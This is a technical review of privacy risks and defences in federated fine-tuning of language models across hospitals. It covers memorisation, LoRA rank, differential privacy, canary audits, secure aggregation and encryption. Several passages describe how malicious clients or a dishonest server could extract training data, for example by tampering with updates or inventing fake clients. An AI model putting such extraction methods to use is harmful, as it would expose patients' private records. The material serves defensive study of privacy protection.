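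On mixtures with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden size, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly and produced no false sentences, while earlier attacks recovered none exactly. Hiding individual updates would not stop it, because it uses only the models that the server sends to everyone. Its assumptions are narrow, however. It treats the difference between two models as a single gradient, which is no longer true after hundreds of local steps. LoRA normally leaves the word tables frozen, which removes the information the attacker starts from. The method was also designed for models that run attention and the following layer side by side, which Llama doesn't do.

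A malicious client can increase the leakage of training data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one such client, knowing only the format of another client's secret, can send updates that make the secret easier to extract. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023), active interference had a modest effect, raising the score for reconstructed data on Google's Gemma model from 125 to 137.

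### Whether averaging reduces memorisation

The argument for averaging is that it dilutes whatever only one client has. If the smallest hospital's training shifts the weights towards reproducing a rare note, the average keeps only 5% of that shift, but it keeps in full any change that all five hospitals make. But the hospital trains on the same note again in the next round, starting from a model that already contains part of the shift.

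Bossy and colleagues tested this with three clients, each holding a different set of medical exam or research questions. They mixed in real patient records from a collection of 1,304 records on 296 patients, and repeated 30% of the records ten times. The clients trained for five rounds, going through all their data in each round. For comparison, the researchers also trained a single model on the pooled data. As a control, they ran the extraction test on the models before fine-tuning, and these models completed fewer than 0.06% of the test passages exactly.

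Federated training generally led to less memorisation than pooled training. Thakkar and colleagues (2021) had found the same with a next-word predictor of only 1.3 million parameters. But with full fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B memorised slightly more in the federated runs, and Bossy and colleagues still called the rates alarming. Memorisation also increased with every round. Averaging was not the only difference between the federated and pooled runs. Each client also had its own learning rate, which Bossy and colleagues suggest as a reason for the Llama 2 result, and the clients' data differed in kind, which tends to reduce memorisation. Averaging over a few organisations therefore usually reduces memorisation, but not reliably enough for a hospital to count on.

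### Whether LoRA reduces memorisation

The evidence for LoRA is stronger. In the same federated experiments, it reduced memorisation by up to a factor of 10 compared with full fine-tuning. The reduction was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral 7B. Accuracy on medical exam questions was similar with both methods. After the last round, Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.4% with LoRA and 57.8% with full fine-tuning, while Mistral 7B scored 60.8% with LoRA and 60.2% with full fine-tuning.

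How much LoRA protects depends on its rank. Bossy and colleagues varied the rank for Llama 3.2 3B, in pooled training only.

| LoRA rank | Exact match, record appears once | Exact match, record repeated ten times | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.31% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.42% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
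| 1024 | 0.63% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

At rank 1024, the BLEU score for repeated records was 0.623, practically the same as for full fine-tuning of this model in another of the paper's experiments. So LoRA protects the data only at low rank, and offers almost no protection at high rank. Training settings also matter. Rank 16 scored 0.06 for repeated records in this test, but ordinary LoRA runs on the same model scored between 0.29 and 0.42 elsewhere in the paper, where rank 16 is the stated default. Bossy and colleagues note that a badly chosen learning rate can cause considerable memorisation even with LoRA.

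Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, also found much less memorisation with LoRA. In their experiments on GPT-2, neither a larger model nor repeated text increased memorisation, although both usually do. The table contradicts this for repeated text, and Bossy and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is too small to show the effect. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with pooled data. LoRA lowered its BLEU score from 0.55 to 0.17 on legal texts, but only to 0.50 on financial texts.

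Guo and colleagues are more doubtful. With LoRA at rank 32, their 1- and 3-billion-parameter models leaked little, but their training error also stayed high, so they had not learned much from the emails. The 13-billion-parameter model did learn, and leaked soon after training began. Bossy and colleagues measured usefulness with exam questions, and the sensitive records were extra text that the model didn't need for the exam, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how well the model fitted the emails. The hospitals are closer to the second case, because their model has to learn from the same notes that it must not repeat. They would have to measure both leakage and usefulness on their own task before relying on a low rank.

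### Model size and membership inference

A foundation model's size hinders membership inference attacks that train many comparison models, because that training takes more compute. It offers less protection against a client that compares the shared model with the original, since the client already has both and only has to run them.

*Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists membership inference among the threats to such systems. Published evidence gives little reason to think that larger models leak less. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, leakage grew with model size, although Bossy and colleagues saw one exception under federated full fine-tuning, where a 1-billion-parameter Llama memorised more than a 3-billion-parameter one.

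These federated experiments measured extraction, but an extraction test also works as a strict membership test. A tester gives the model the start of a record and concludes that the model trained on it if the continuation is exact. At rank 256, this would catch 49% of the repeated records in the table. The false-positive rate would be below 0.06% if a trained model completes unfamiliar records as rarely as an untrained one. For records that appear once, the test would catch only 0.57%. Those patients are still at risk, because a test that compares probabilities can detect a trace too weak to produce a verbatim copy. LoRA may help here too. Bossy and colleagues cite work by Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2025) in which LoRA made models more resistant to membership inference.

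### Removing duplicates and personal details

In the table, the model at rank 64 reproduced repeated records about 70 times as often as single ones, which suggests that each hospital should remove duplicates before training. Duplicates are hard to find in clinical notes because doctors copy passages from one note into the next, and a search for identical files misses them. A patient treated at two hospitals may also have nearly the same history in both, and neither hospital can find that overlap from its own notes alone. Even perfect deduplication would leave the records that appear once, and the model still completed some of those at higher ranks.

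Removing names and other identifying details limits the harm when a note does leak, but software misses some of them. Bossy and colleagues cite a test in which none of three standard tools removed every identifying detail from the same collection of patient records. Hu, Zhang and colleagues masked the personal details that GPT-4o had marked in their legal documents and trained again. The number of details extracted from Qwen1-8B fell only from 2,034 to 2,017. This is weak evidence about masking, however, because the model could already produce most of what the attack found before it was trained on the documents. A note without a name can still identify someone through a rare disease, an age and an admission date.

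Changing the training objective can reduce copying further. Goldfish loss excludes some tokens, for example about one in three, from the error that training tries to reduce. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it tends to go wrong when reciting a passage. When Bossy and colleagues combined this setting with LoRA on Llama 3.2 3B, the BLEU score for repeated records fell from 0.29 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 54.9%. The hospitals could easily add goldfish loss, but a low score on one extraction test doesn't guarantee that a better attack would fail. A formal limit on what any attack can learn requires differential privacy.

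## Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one note, or any one hospital, can change the result of training. Training adds random noise, so the same data could produce many different models. Differential privacy guarantees that each of these models is almost as likely without a given note as with it.

### What epsilon and delta mean

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, use the standard definition. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

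$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Suppose $D$ contains a patient's note and $D'$ does not. Including the note can multiply an attacker's chance of finding any given feature in the model by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small $\delta$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and almost 3,000 when it is 8.

This gives a direct limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be all the models on which the attacker's test flags the note. The left side is then the test's true-positive rate and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate, so

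$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta .$$

At an epsilon of 1, a test that wrongly flags one in 1,000 records from outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 0.27% of the training records. This limit holds for any attack and any amount of computing power, and nothing anyone later does with the model weakens it.

Delta has to be very small. A procedure that picks one of the hospitals' 100,000 notes at random and publishes it meets the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1 in 100,000. Sun and colleagues used that delta in their experiments, but it would be too large for the hospitals.

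Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't cover facts that many records support. If thousands of clinical notes show that a drug causes a rash, the model may learn this, and someone could apply it to a patient whose note was never in the data.

### One note or a whole hospital

The definition does not specify what counts as a record. Record-level protection hides the presence of one training example, such as a clinical note. Client-level protection hides everything one client contributed, which for the largest hospital means all 40,000 notes. On phones this is also called user-level protection, since one phone usually belongs to one person.

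Note-level differential privacy gives a patient with 20 notes a much weaker guarantee than a patient with one, because the general bound for a group of records multiplies epsilon by the size of the group. An epsilon of 0.5 per note becomes 10 for the patient with 20 notes. Hospitals could apply differential privacy at the patient level instead, but they would have to group the notes by patient first, and someone treated at two hospitals would still count as two patients.

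The protection that differential privacy offers depends heavily on the unit it covers. Google used it to pretrain VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, and *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents entered the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a passage that occurs in seven sequences, the group bound allows an epsilon of 14. In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences mention. They say user-level protection would be better wherever it is clear which data belongs to which person.

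### Clipping, noise and the running total

For client-level protection, a round of federated training changes as follows:

1. Each client trains as usual and computes its update $\Delta_i$.
2. The client clips the update. If its norm (its length as a vector) is above a limit $C$, the client scales it down to $C$. With $C = 1$, an update of norm 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of norm 0.4 stays as it is.
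3. The server adds up the $m$ clipped updates. One client can now change this sum by at most $C$.
4. Someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every coordinate of the sum, where $z$ is the noise multiplier.
5. The server divides by $m$ and applies the result to the shared model.

In one formula, the average update is

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, z^2C^2 I)\right).$$

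This average gives every client the same weight, so the largest hospital no longer counts for 40%.

For record-level protection, each hospital performs the same operations locally using DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm. At every training step, the hospital computes a separate gradient for each note in the batch, clips each gradient to $C$, sums them and adds noise.

Each release uses up some privacy, so an accounting program keeps a running total. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound in which epsilon falls as the noise increases, and grows in proportion to the share of notes in each batch and roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Small random batches help because a note can't influence steps whose batches leave it out.

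Google can't rely on random sampling for its phone keyboard, Gboard, because a phone trains only when it is charging and on an unmetered network. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead limit how often each phone takes part. They use the DP-FTRL algorithm, which adds noise to the running total of updates, and a timer that stops a phone from training again for two to six days. In the next-word models they report, no phone took part more than eight times.

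### Who adds the noise

The noise is calculated the same way whoever adds it, but the protection depends on who does. In the table, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total noise required in the sum.

| Who adds noise | Whom it protects against | Noise in the sum of five updates |
|---|---|---|
| The server, after adding up the updates | Other hospitals, users of the model, outsiders with a stolen copy | $\sigma$ |
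| Each hospital, enough to protect its own update | All of these and the vendor | $2.2\,\sigma$ |
| The hospitals jointly, each adding a share | All of these and the vendor, if the vendor sees only the sum | $\sigma$ |

When the server adds the noise, the hospitals have to trust the vendor, who sees how their data affects the model before adding the noise and could leave it out. Google's keyboard also relies on noise added by the server. For two of the keyboard models, Xu and colleagues also used secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates, but the server still added the noise.

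If each hospital adds its own full noise, the hospitals don't have to trust the server, but this reduces accuracy more because the standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of hospitals. It also makes a malicious update harder to spot. With joint noise, each of the five hospitals adds only $\sigma/\sqrt{5}$, so the total is no larger than with a trusted server. But hospitals that collude can subtract their own shares, and if four do so, the fifth is protected by only 45% of the intended noise.

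A single reported epsilon can hide how much weaker a privacy guarantee is against the server than against outsiders. Liu and colleagues have each client protect its own records, and they prove a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ against outsiders and $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/q}$ against the server, where $N$ is the number of clients and $q$ is the share that takes part in each round. Their language experiments use 20 clients and a share of 20%, so the epsilon against the server is 10 times larger. If the epsilons of 1 to 3 that they report are for outsiders, those for the server are 10 to 30.

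### Why five hospitals can't hide a whole hospital

Suppose the hospitals train 4 million parameters, about what rank-16 LoRA adds to 32 of the 4096 by 4096 matrices in the earlier example. With $C = 1$ and noise of standard deviation 1 on each coordinate of the sum, the noise has a norm of about $\sqrt{4{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}000$. Averaging over five clients reduces that norm to 400. The average of the clipped updates has a norm of at most 1, so the noise is at least 400 times as large. Averaging over 10,000 phones would reduce the norm of the same noise to 0.2.

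Training can tolerate noise somewhat larger than the signal because the noise points in a random direction each round, while the signal's direction stays similar. Xu and colleagues used 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. For a model of 4.4 million parameters, the noise in one average is then about 2.3 times the largest possible signal if each round gets fresh noise, and the models were still good enough to launch. This result does not show that training can tolerate noise 400 times the signal.

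Even that much noise would give the hospitals little privacy. Xu and colleagues measure privacy loss with zCDP, a variant of differential privacy. Its one parameter, rho, adds up over rounds and can be converted to epsilon and delta. A noise multiplier of 1 adds 0.5 to rho each round. Since every hospital takes part in every round, rho would reach 10 after 20 rounds, compared with 0.25 to 1.86 over the whole training of Google's next-word models.

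A consortium has few members but many records, so it usually protects individual records. With batches of 2,000 notes per hospital, each training step uses 10,000 notes and the noise returns to 0.2, or 0.45 if every hospital adds the full amount. But a batch of that size is 40% of the smallest hospital's notes, so patients there would lose privacy faster than patients at the largest hospital. Record-level protection also reveals more about the hospital itself, such as a specialism or an unusual prescribing habit. That may matter commercially, but the hospitals' participation is not secret and patients need protection most.

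Training fewer parameters shrinks the norm of the noise. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would raise the norm from 400 to about 18,000. A smaller norm doesn't translate directly into better accuracy, though. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on single-machine training in which reducing the number of trained parameters did not improve private fine-tuning much.

### Noise in LoRA's two matrices

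LoRA adds a difficulty of its own, because the model uses the product of two noisy matrices. Write $\xi_B$ and $\xi_A$ for the noise in $B$ and $A$. Then

$$(B + \xi_B)(A + \xi_A) = BA + \xi_B A + B\,\xi_A + \xi_B\,\xi_A .$$

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. Each of its entries is a sum of $r$ products, so at rank 8 and a noise level of 1 it is about $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as large as the noise that full fine-tuning would add to the same entry. At a noise level of 0.1 it is much smaller. Sun and colleagues calculate that 1,000 rounds of ten steps with batches of 200 need a noise level of 0.99 for an epsilon of 6 on a sentiment dataset, and at that level the term exceeds the noise from full fine-tuning. Their comparison uses unscaled noise, but in real training the learning rate and the batch size shrink the noise in both factors, so their product shrinks twice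 over. This suggests that the harm comes mostly from noise that builds up over many steps.

Their remedy, FFA-LoRA, freezes $A$ at its random starting value $A_0$ and trains only $B$. The noisy model is then

$$(B + \xi_B)A_0 = BA_0 + \xi_B A_0 ,$$

with a single noise term. Freezing $A$ also fixes the averaging problem that LoRA has without any noise, since the average of $B_1A_0$ and $B_2A_0$ is exactly the average $B$ times $A_0$. It halves the communication as well.

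Sun and colleagues tested both methods on RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters. They used three clients, each of which protected its own records. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

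| Task | Method | No privacy | Epsilon 6 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | LoRA | 82.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| MNLI | FFA-LoRA | 85.1 | 78.8 | 75.1 |
| QNLI | LoRA | 89.0 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| QNLI | FFA-LoRA | 90.4 | 87.3 | 81.5 |
| SST-2 | LoRA | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.1 |
| SST-2 | FFA-LoRA | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.5 |

Ordinary LoRA's 33.8% on MNLI is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. The collapse is probably due largely to how Sun and colleagues split the data, with 90% of each client's MNLI examples carrying the same label. Ordinary LoRA was unstable on this split even without differential privacy, with a standard deviation of almost 11 points between runs. Liu and colleagues used a smaller RoBERTa, 20 clients, a milder split and a different optimiser. In their experiment, ordinary LoRA reached 79.9% on MNLI at an epsilon of 1 and FFA-LoRA reached 81.1%, a lead of about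 one point, compared with 41 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

Freezing $A$ also restricts what the adapter can learn, as *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) points out. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) found that FFA-LoRA performed poorly when the server did the clipping, a setting it wasn't designed for. *DEeR* (2024) notes that removing the product of the two noises still leaves the terms that contain only one of them, which grow from round to round.

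Later methods train both matrices, but not at the same time. *Federated Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, describes the general approach, in which clients train and send one matrix each round and hold the other fixed. RoLoRA alternates between $A$ and $B$ from round to round. LA-LoRA, the method of Liu and colleagues, alternates at every local step and then smooths each noisy gradient by averaging neighbouring entries. This smoothing does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the noise has already been added. On MNLI at an epsilon of 1, RoLoRA scored 81.5% and LA-LoRA 82.4%.

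Alternation eliminates the product of the noises in a single step, as Liu and colleagues say, but after two steps both matrices contain noise and the product returns. Alternation may instead help because each gradient takes the other matrix's latest noise into account, so training can correct some of it. The gains are small on language tasks but much larger on images, where LA-LoRA beat RoLoRA by 16.8 points on one dataset at the same epsilon.

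### What private training has cost so far

Google's keyboard is the best evidence that client-level protection can work with little loss of utility. Its first model with a formal privacy guarantee, a language model for Spanish, went into use in February 2022, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). A later update to *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that Google had replaced all its remaining federated keyboard language models with differentially private ones by May 2025.

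Xu and colleagues compared private next-word models with the non-private networks they replaced, in live tests on users. For US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the rate at which people picked a suggestion changed by −0.39% to +0.19%, and accuracy rose slightly. Google had pretrained the private models on public web pages, which may have offset some of the performance lost to privacy. The gains in several European languages were larger, but the private networks there replaced a simpler kind of model, so those gains don't show how much privacy reduces performance. For the models that re-rank words as people type, epsilon was between 5.1 and 9.6 per device, at a delta of one in ten billion.

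These models are tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and each draws on a population of 0.8 to 16.6 million phones. The models with the largest populations tended to get the strongest privacy guarantees, and no hospital consortium can assemble that many clients.

VaultGemma gives an idea of how much performance a model loses when differential privacy covers all of pretraining. Google trained it on one computing cluster, without federation, so none of the loss comes from differences between clients' data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, released in 2019.

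| Test (score in per cent) | VaultGemma, epsilon 2 | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's quality as roughly that of non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is due to Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than to privacy. To test for memorisation, Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens with the original text. It found no memorisation, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some text.

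Differential privacy also requires a lot of computing. VaultGemma trained on batches of about 518,000 sequences, which reduces the noise to about 4% of the largest possible signal, by the same calculation as before. Sinha and McKenna advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without differential privacy. They also find that increasing epsilon has diminishing returns unless the data or computing increases too.

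Accuracy on classification tasks can understate how much differential privacy harms a fine-tuned model, because models that generate text can also lose factual accuracy, which those tasks don't measure. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tightening epsilon from 3 to 1 lowered LA-LoRA's accuracy by at most 1.1 points on four language tasks. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested generated text instead. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, without federation and with privacy protection applied to each 512-token sequence. They then had the model write articles on AI topics that emerged after its original training data ended, and measured the share of claims that the real article supported.

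The share was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at an epsilon of 8 produced no measurable gain on these topics. On science topics, which overlap more with what GPT-J had already learned, the loss was about 2.5 points. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem, since the private models often scored better on it.

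This matters for the hospitals because the private model wrote false information in place of what it had failed to learn. Such a model is safer to use for extracting diagnoses from a note it is given than for answering questions from memory, particularly about rare conditions that only a few notes mention.

### Testing a guarantee with planted records

A bug in the clipping or the accounting can void the guarantee without any visible sign. To check for such failures, an auditor writes invented notes, often called canaries, includes a random half of them in the training data, and then runs a membership test on the finished model.

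Suppose a hospital writes 1,000 notes about fictitious patients and trains on 500. The test flags 100 of the 500 it used and 2 of the 500 it held back, so the true-positive rate is 20% and the false-positive rate 0.4%. Turning the earlier inequality around gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.20 - \delta}{0.004} \approx 3.9 .$$

If the vendor had claimed an epsilon of 1, something would almost certainly be wrong, even allowing for chance in such small counts. A hospital can run this audit itself on the shared model, without telling the vendor which notes are invented.

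An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because a better membership test might have found more leakage. The audit's sample size also limits how much leakage it can detect. Even if the test flagged none of the 500 notes held out of training, the true false-positive rate could be about 0.6%, so the audit could not demonstrate an epsilon above about 5.

Xu and colleagues report that Google audited some earlier keyboard models empirically before it could give a formal guarantee. Tools for such audits are now easier to get. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents an open-source library for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing. Google used parts of the library to train VaultGemma.

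### Whether a large epsilon still protects

If an attacker wrongly flags one in 1,000 records from outside the training set, differential privacy still allows them to correctly identify up to 2% of training records at an epsilon of 3 and up to 40% at 6. At 8 the limit is above 99.9%, too high to matter in practice. Many of the results above, including those for most of Google's keyboard models, have an epsilon between 5 and 16.

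Defenders of large epsilon values argue that the privacy bound describes the worst case. The standard accounting assumes an attacker who knows every other record and sees the noisy result of every step, and few real attackers have nearly that much information. Clipping and noise also interfere with known attacks at any epsilon. Clipping alone stopped MineGrad, and the loss of rare facts in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments suggests that even an epsilon of 16 changes what a model learns from a handful of documents.

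This reply is stronger for a clinician who only queries the finished model than for the other hospitals or the vendor, who follow the training round by round and are therefore much closer to the attacker assumed in the privacy accounting. Feng and Tramèr's tampered models leaked almost as much as the guarantee allowed, which shows that an attacker can also create the worst case deliberately. The epsilon for one note also understates the risk to a patient who has twenty notes.

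An epsilon of 1 or 2 for each patient would be strong protection without further evidence. An epsilon of 8 is better than no noise, but the protection then depends on known attacks being weak, and the hospitals would have to keep testing it as attacks improve.

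## Hiding individual updates with cryptography and trusted hardware

Gradient inversion works best when the vendor can see one hospital's update on its own, but training requires only the weighted average of all five. Secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments each produce this combined update while hiding the individual ones. They require extra computing time and communication, but they add no noise, so they don't reduce accuracy as differential privacy does.

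### Masks that cancel in the sum

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol in which the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates, and the clients learn nothing about one another's updates.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up the numbers 12, 30 and 7. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 138 becomes 38. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the vendor doesn't know: 45 for A and B, 81 for A and C, and 60 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its own number and the other subtracts it.

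| Hospital | Own number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +45, +81 | 38 |
| B | 30 | −45, +60 | 45 |
| C | 7 | −81, −60 | 66 |

The three numbers sent add up to 149, which wraps around to 49, the correct total. Every other set of three numbers with that total fits the messages equally well, so the vendor learns nothing else. In general, if $x_u$ is client $u$'s update and $s_{u,v}$ the mask it shares with client $v$, the client sends

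$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod{R},$$

where $R$ is the point at which the arithmetic wraps around.

A real update has millions of values, most of them fractions, so the clients first convert them to whole numbers. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) report in *DisAgg* that this rounding hardly affects the model if the range has at least $2^{32}$ whole numbers. For a weighted average, each hospital can multiply its update by its number of notes before masking, and send that number as one more masked value.

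Two hospitals can generate the same mask from a short shared secret, so they don't have to send each other a mask the length of the update. Each hospital publishes a public key and keeps a private key. Any two hospitals can then each combine their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret number, which the vendor cannot compute from the public keys. A random-number generator expands this number into a full-length mask.

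### When a hospital drops out

If B's connection fails after A and C have sent their numbers, the vendor adds 38 and 66 and gets 4 instead of 19, because the masks that A and C share with B are still in the sum.

Bonawitz and colleagues prepare for this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any $t$ of them are enough to rebuild it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. Before the round, each hospital splits its private key and gives one piece to each of the others. If B drops out, the remaining hospitals send the vendor their pieces of B's key. The vendor rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 45 and 60, and corrects the total to 4 − 45 + 60 = 19.

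But B may only have been slow. If B's masked number arrived after the vendor had rebuilt B's key, the vendor could remove the masks and read the number. Each hospital therefore adds another mask from a private seed, and splits that seed among the others too. In the recovery step described in *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021), the remaining clients send pieces of the pairwise secrets for clients that dropped out, and pieces of the private seeds for those that finished. They must never send both for the same client.

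A malicious server could try to get both by telling some hospitals that B had dropped out and others that it had finished. The stronger version of the protocol adds a step in which the clients sign the list of those who finished. With five hospitals, this is safe only if $t$ is high enough. Suppose $t$ is 3 and one hospital colludes with the vendor. The vendor can tell two of the other hospitals that B dropped out and the remaining two that it finished, and the colluding hospital supplies the third piece in both cases. Setting $t$ to 4 prevents this, but then the round fails if more than one hospital drops out.

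A malicious server could also invent clients. If four of the five hospitals were fakes run by the vendor, it could subtract their updates from the total and read the fifth. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a public registry of keys, in which clients can register only for themselves. Hospitals with contracts can check each other's keys directly, which is much harder for phones.

### What masking costs

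Masking at most roughly doubles the size of the upload. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that 1,024 clients with about a million 16-bit values each send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. For 16,384 clients with about 17 million values each, the factor is 1.98. Most of the increase comes from sending each value with enough bits to hold the total, since the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits. *OLYMPIA* (2023) puts each client's communication at the length of the update plus a part that grows with the number of clients. For five hospitals, that added part is negligible.

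LoRA makes masked updates much smaller because it trains only a small share of a model's parameters. In *FATE-LLM*, Fan, Kang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model ChatGLM-6B with LoRA, which trained 3.6 million of its 6.17 billion parameters, or 0.058%. (The paper labels these figures as megabytes, but they match the parameter counts.) At 32 bits per value, a masked LoRA update takes about 14 MB and a masked update of the whole model about 25 GB. With five hospitals, each also has to generate five masks of that length, which takes 72 MB of random numbers with LoRA and about 123 GB without it.

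The number of pairs becomes a problem when there are very many clients. Five hospitals form 10 pairs, but 10,000 phones form about 50 million. Later protocols reduce the number of pairs by having each client share masks with only a few others. DisAgg replaces masks by having each client split its update into pieces and send them, encrypted, to a small committee of other clients. Each committee member adds up the pieces it receives and forwards only its total, and the server combines these totals into the full sum.

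Mehmood and colleagues report that DisAgg is 4.6 times as fast as OPA, the previous best protocol, for 100,000 clients with 100,000 values each. Based on a timing model, they expect it to be 25 times as fast for a million clients with a million values each. The protocol assumes an honest-but-curious server and a limited number of colluding clients. It offers little benefit to a group of five hospitals, because they form few pairs and most of them would be on the committee.

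### Adding encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on numbers without decrypting them. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes partial schemes, which support either addition or multiplication, from fully homomorphic ones, which support both. The server needs little more than addition to average updates.

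Paillier encryption, an older partial scheme, shows how this can work. To encrypt a number $m$, a client picks a random $r$ and computes

$$E(m) = g^m\, r^n \bmod n^2,$$

where $g$ and $n$ are public. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives

$$E(a)\,E(b) = g^{a+b}\,(r_a r_b)^n \bmod n^2,$$

which is a valid encryption of $a + b$. The hospitals would encrypt their updates, the vendor would multiply them together, and the hospitals would decrypt the result. The vendor would never see even the sum. A hospital that drops out leaves no masks to clean up, because its numbers are simply missing from the total.

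The drawback is that ciphertexts are large. One Paillier ciphertext takes 512 bytes at a common key length. CKKS, a newer scheme for approximate arithmetic, packs thousands of values into one ciphertext, but it still needs about 50 bytes per value when every ciphertext is full, at the settings *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses for a 3-billion-parameter model. The table applies these sizes to the ChatGLM updates.

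| Form of the update | LoRA, 3.6 million values | Whole model, 6.17 billion values |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, 16 bits per value | 7 MB | 12 GB |
| Masked, 32 bits per value | 14 MB | 25 GB |
| CKKS, fully packed | 180 MB | 310 GB |
| Paillier, one value per ciphertext | 1.8 GB | 3.2 TB |

Encrypting a whole LoRA update with CKKS is feasible for a hospital with a good connection, but encrypting a full-model update every round is hardly practical. Encryption and arithmetic on ciphertexts also take time. Several systems therefore encrypt only the values thought to be most revealing.

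### SHE-LoRA: encrypting a few columns

SHE-LoRA encrypts selected columns of LoRA's $A$ matrix, which acts directly on the client's data, and sends $B$ unencrypted. It works with whole columns because one encrypted entry in a column of $A$ makes the entire corresponding column of $BA$ encrypted. A round has five steps:

1. Each client scores the columns of $A$. The score of column $j$ is $\sum_i |A_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$, the total size of its weights times the strength of the matching input in the client's data. Weights of 0.2 and −0.1 with an input strength of 10 score 3, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with a strength of 1 score 1.
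2. The client sends the server its preferred columns in a form of encryption that hides the values but keeps their order. The server picks a common set, weighing how many clients chose each column, how high it scored and how much each client can afford to encrypt.
3. The client moves the chosen columns to one end of the matrix and encrypts them with CKKS.
4. The server multiplies each client's $B$ by the readable and the encrypted parts of its $A$, and averages the products. This avoids the cross terms that appear when a server averages $A$ and $B$ separately.
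5. The clients decrypt their part of the result and factor it back into two small matrices.

For OpenLLaMA-3B, the clients' budgets ranged from 0.125% to 0.5% of the columns, which is 4 to 16 out of 3,200.

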